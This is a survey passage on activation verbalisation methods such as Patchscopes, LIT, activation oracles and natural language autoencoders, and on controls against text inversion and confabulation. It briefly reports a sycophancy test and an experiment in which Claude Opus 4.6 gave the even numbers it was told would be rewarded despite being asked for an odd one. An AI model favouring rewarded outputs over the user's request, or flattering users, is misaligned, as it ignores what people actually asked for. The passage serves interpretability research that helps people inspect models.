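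*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested two such methods. Patchscopes inserts a single activation into a language model, usually a copy of the target, while that model processes a prompt. LIT (latent interpretation tuning) trains the describing model to answer questions using the activations for the whole text. A standard benchmark includes questions such as what the currency is in a country mentioned in the text. As a control, Li and colleagues gave an ordinary copy of the model the text and the question but no activations. The table shows average accuracy over six tasks.

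| Source of the answer | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Activations, LIT | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Activations, Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Text alone | 0.64 | 0.68 |

The benchmark therefore can't show that a description reveals anything beyond the input. A second experiment showed how the methods could do well on it without revealing anything more. Li and colleagues trained a separate model to reconstruct the input text from the activations, then had an ordinary language model answer from the reconstruction. On four of the six tasks, this did at least as well as LIT. Researchers now call this text inversion, where the explainer reads the activations only to recover text that the user already has.

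To test whether the methods could report information that only the target had learned, Li and colleagues trained target models on biographies of invented people. In the first version, a person's name gave clues to the facts, as a typically Italian name might suggest Italy. LIT named the right country 72% of the time, compared with 36% for the text-only control. When they shuffled the facts among the people and trained a new target, LIT's accuracy fell to 3%. Its answers from this target's activations matched the original facts better than the shuffled ones the target had learned. In a third version, with invented names and invented facts, every method scored zero.

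This is strong evidence that the describing models were filling in plausible answers, but weaker evidence that they failed to use readable information, because the facts may have been hard to find in those activations. In a related experiment with at most ten possible values per fact, a linear probe was right only 18% to 38% of the time.

Li and colleagues also reversed the experiment, teaching the invented facts to the describing model but not to the target. A faithful description of the target should then have contained none of these facts, but the two methods still gave the invented answer 12% to 50% of the time. Some of the Patchscopes successes may be luck, because the method produces one output per layer and is scored as correct if any output contains the answer.

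### Secrets that are missing from the text

*Activation Oracles* (2025) responds to the problem of text inversion with tests whose answers do not appear in the input. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer a wide mix of questions about activations. In a common test, researchers fine-tune a target model to hint at a secret word without saying it, and the oracle has to name the word.

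Verbalisers, models trained to put activations into words, can sometimes do this even for a model they were not trained on. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied existing verbalisers, unchanged, to twelve models with a secret word ("moon", "ship" or "snow"). The descriptions named the secret word at 14% to 27% of positions in the text. This is better evidence than naming a currency correctly. But a reader could also guess the word if the text contained a good enough hint, so a text-only control is still useful.

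Another control measures how often an explainer produces a target word when that word is wrong. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) ran this control on a set of fine-tuned models, each with its own target word. False alarms were rare for most words. With one base model, however, "book" appeared in 40% of the descriptions of models with a different target word, so a correct "book" from that explainer is weak evidence.

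Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, answer a different criticism, that oracles perform near chance on some yes-or-no questions. On a test for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), the original oracle was 50% accurate because it tended to answer "No" regardless of the question. But it tended to give "Yes" a higher probability when "Yes" was correct than when it wasn't (AUROC 0.83), so its probabilities contained information that the usual cutoff hid.

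Bauer and colleagues also trained oracles on questions designed to resist text inversion. They had a language model split a target's written reasoning in two and write a question about the second half. The question was meant to be hard to answer from the text of the first half, but it might be answerable from that half's activations. This and other changes raised the score on their benchmark from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance. The researchers call the gain in capability marginal, and the oracles did not outperform simple linear probes even with additional training on narrow tasks.

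Oracles still often give made-up answers, but sampling repeatedly and checking for agreement helps. On the secret-word task, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. Bauer and colleagues found that accuracy rose to 94.3% in cases where at least eight of ten answers agreed, but these were only 19.4% of all cases. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, likewise found that agreement among twenty answers was the best guide to confidence when the oracle wrote free text. Agreement can't reveal a consistent error, such as a habit of answering "book". An oracle's failure to mention a concept also doesn't show that the concept is absent, since *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports fine-tuned oracles with blind spots for particular concepts.

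### Checking a description by reconstruction

Natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced at the AI company Anthropic, do not need questions with known answers. One language model turns an activation into a short text, and a second has to reconstruct the activation from that text alone. Both train to reduce the reconstruction error. The measure of success is

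fraction of variance explained = 1 − (reconstruction error / error from always guessing the average activation)

For three Claude models, the trained systems scored 0.6 to 0.8. Before this training, both halves had learned from summaries of the input text, and that alone gave 0.3 to 0.4, so a summary of what the target has read is enough for roughly half the final score. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a language model given the full input would probably do well on all their benchmark tasks, and they use the benchmarks mainly to track progress during training.

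Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that a text can identify an activation well enough to reconstruct it without describing it truly. If the first model always wrote "king" for "queen" and the reverse, the second could learn the swap and reconstruct the activations just as well. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues agree that the reconstruction objective doesn't force the text to be meaningful. To keep it readable, they rely on the initial summaries and a penalty for drifting from their style. They also paraphrased the texts and translated them into French, which reduced the score only slightly, so the texts are probably not a private code.

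Their best evidence comes from interventions. In one, the researchers told Claude Opus 4.6 that even numbers would be rewarded but asked it for an odd one, and it almost always gave an even number. They then took the description of an activation from the prompt, changed "rewarded" to "penalised", reconstructed an activation from each version and added the difference between the two to the model's activation. The model then gave odd numbers much more often than it did with a change in a random direction. Šekrst and Geld accept that this ties the activation to the choice, but point out that it doesn't show whether the activation holds a belief about rewards, a record of the instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs, since the intervention would have the same effect in each case.

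False details are common in these descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that false claims about the input stayed at a substantial and roughly constant rate during training. Chen (2026) found in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* that, on three families of open models, unsupported details increased as the descriptions became more useful for predicting behaviour. Chen also trained the describing model against the whole range of activations that fit a text instead of a single one. This kept the gains in usefulness and curbed the growth in false details.

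Broad themes are more reliable than names or quotations, and claims that recur at neighbouring words are more often true. But researchers established these rules of thumb using claims about the input, which anyone can check against the text. Nobody knows how well the rules hold for claims about the model's reasoning.

### Explanations as statistical estimates

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes a general version of these controls. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. A standard analysis found regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because it made many comparisons without correcting for chance. The paper argues that an explanation of a network is also an estimate from limited data. It recommends that researchers test the explanation against a null model,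 a comparable system that lacks the proposed mechanism.

The test runs the same explainer on the real network and on *B* null models, such as copies with random weights, and compares how well the explanations score:

*p* = (1 + number of null models that score at least as high as the real one) / (*B* + 1)

If 3 of 100 random networks match the real one, *p* is 4/101, or about 0.04. This test uses the same idea as Adebayo and colleagues' weight test, but it uses many random networks to measure how much the score varies by chance.

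The paper applies the test to probes. Probes on every layer of BERT predicted whether a film review was positive much better than chance. But no layer's results were statistically distinguishable from those of 100 randomly initialised copies, probably because even random activations preserve some information about which words a review contains. This doesn't prove that BERT learned nothing about sentiment, and its lead over the random copies grew in later layers. For parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the random networks. When probes predicted the locations of places, a small Pythia model's final layers clearly beat copies that kept the trained word vectors but had random layers above them.

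A null model with random weights tests whether training matters at all, while one that keeps the trained word vectors tests whether the later layers add anything. For a language model that describes activations, the text-only control is more demanding than random weights, which would be too easy a comparison because they would produce activations unlike any the describing model was trained on.

An explanation can also beat every null model without being the only one that fits. In the paper's example, two internal units, *A* and *B*, both copy an input that is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. An explanation that uses only *A* predicts every output correctly, and so does one that uses only *B*. More data of the same sort can't distinguish them, but setting *A* to 1 while the input is 0 rules out the explanation that uses only *B*, which predicts 0 when the output is 1. Setting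 *B* to 1 instead rules out the explanation that uses only *A*, which leaves the one that includes both units. Finding the interventions that distinguish competing explanations in a large network is an open problem.
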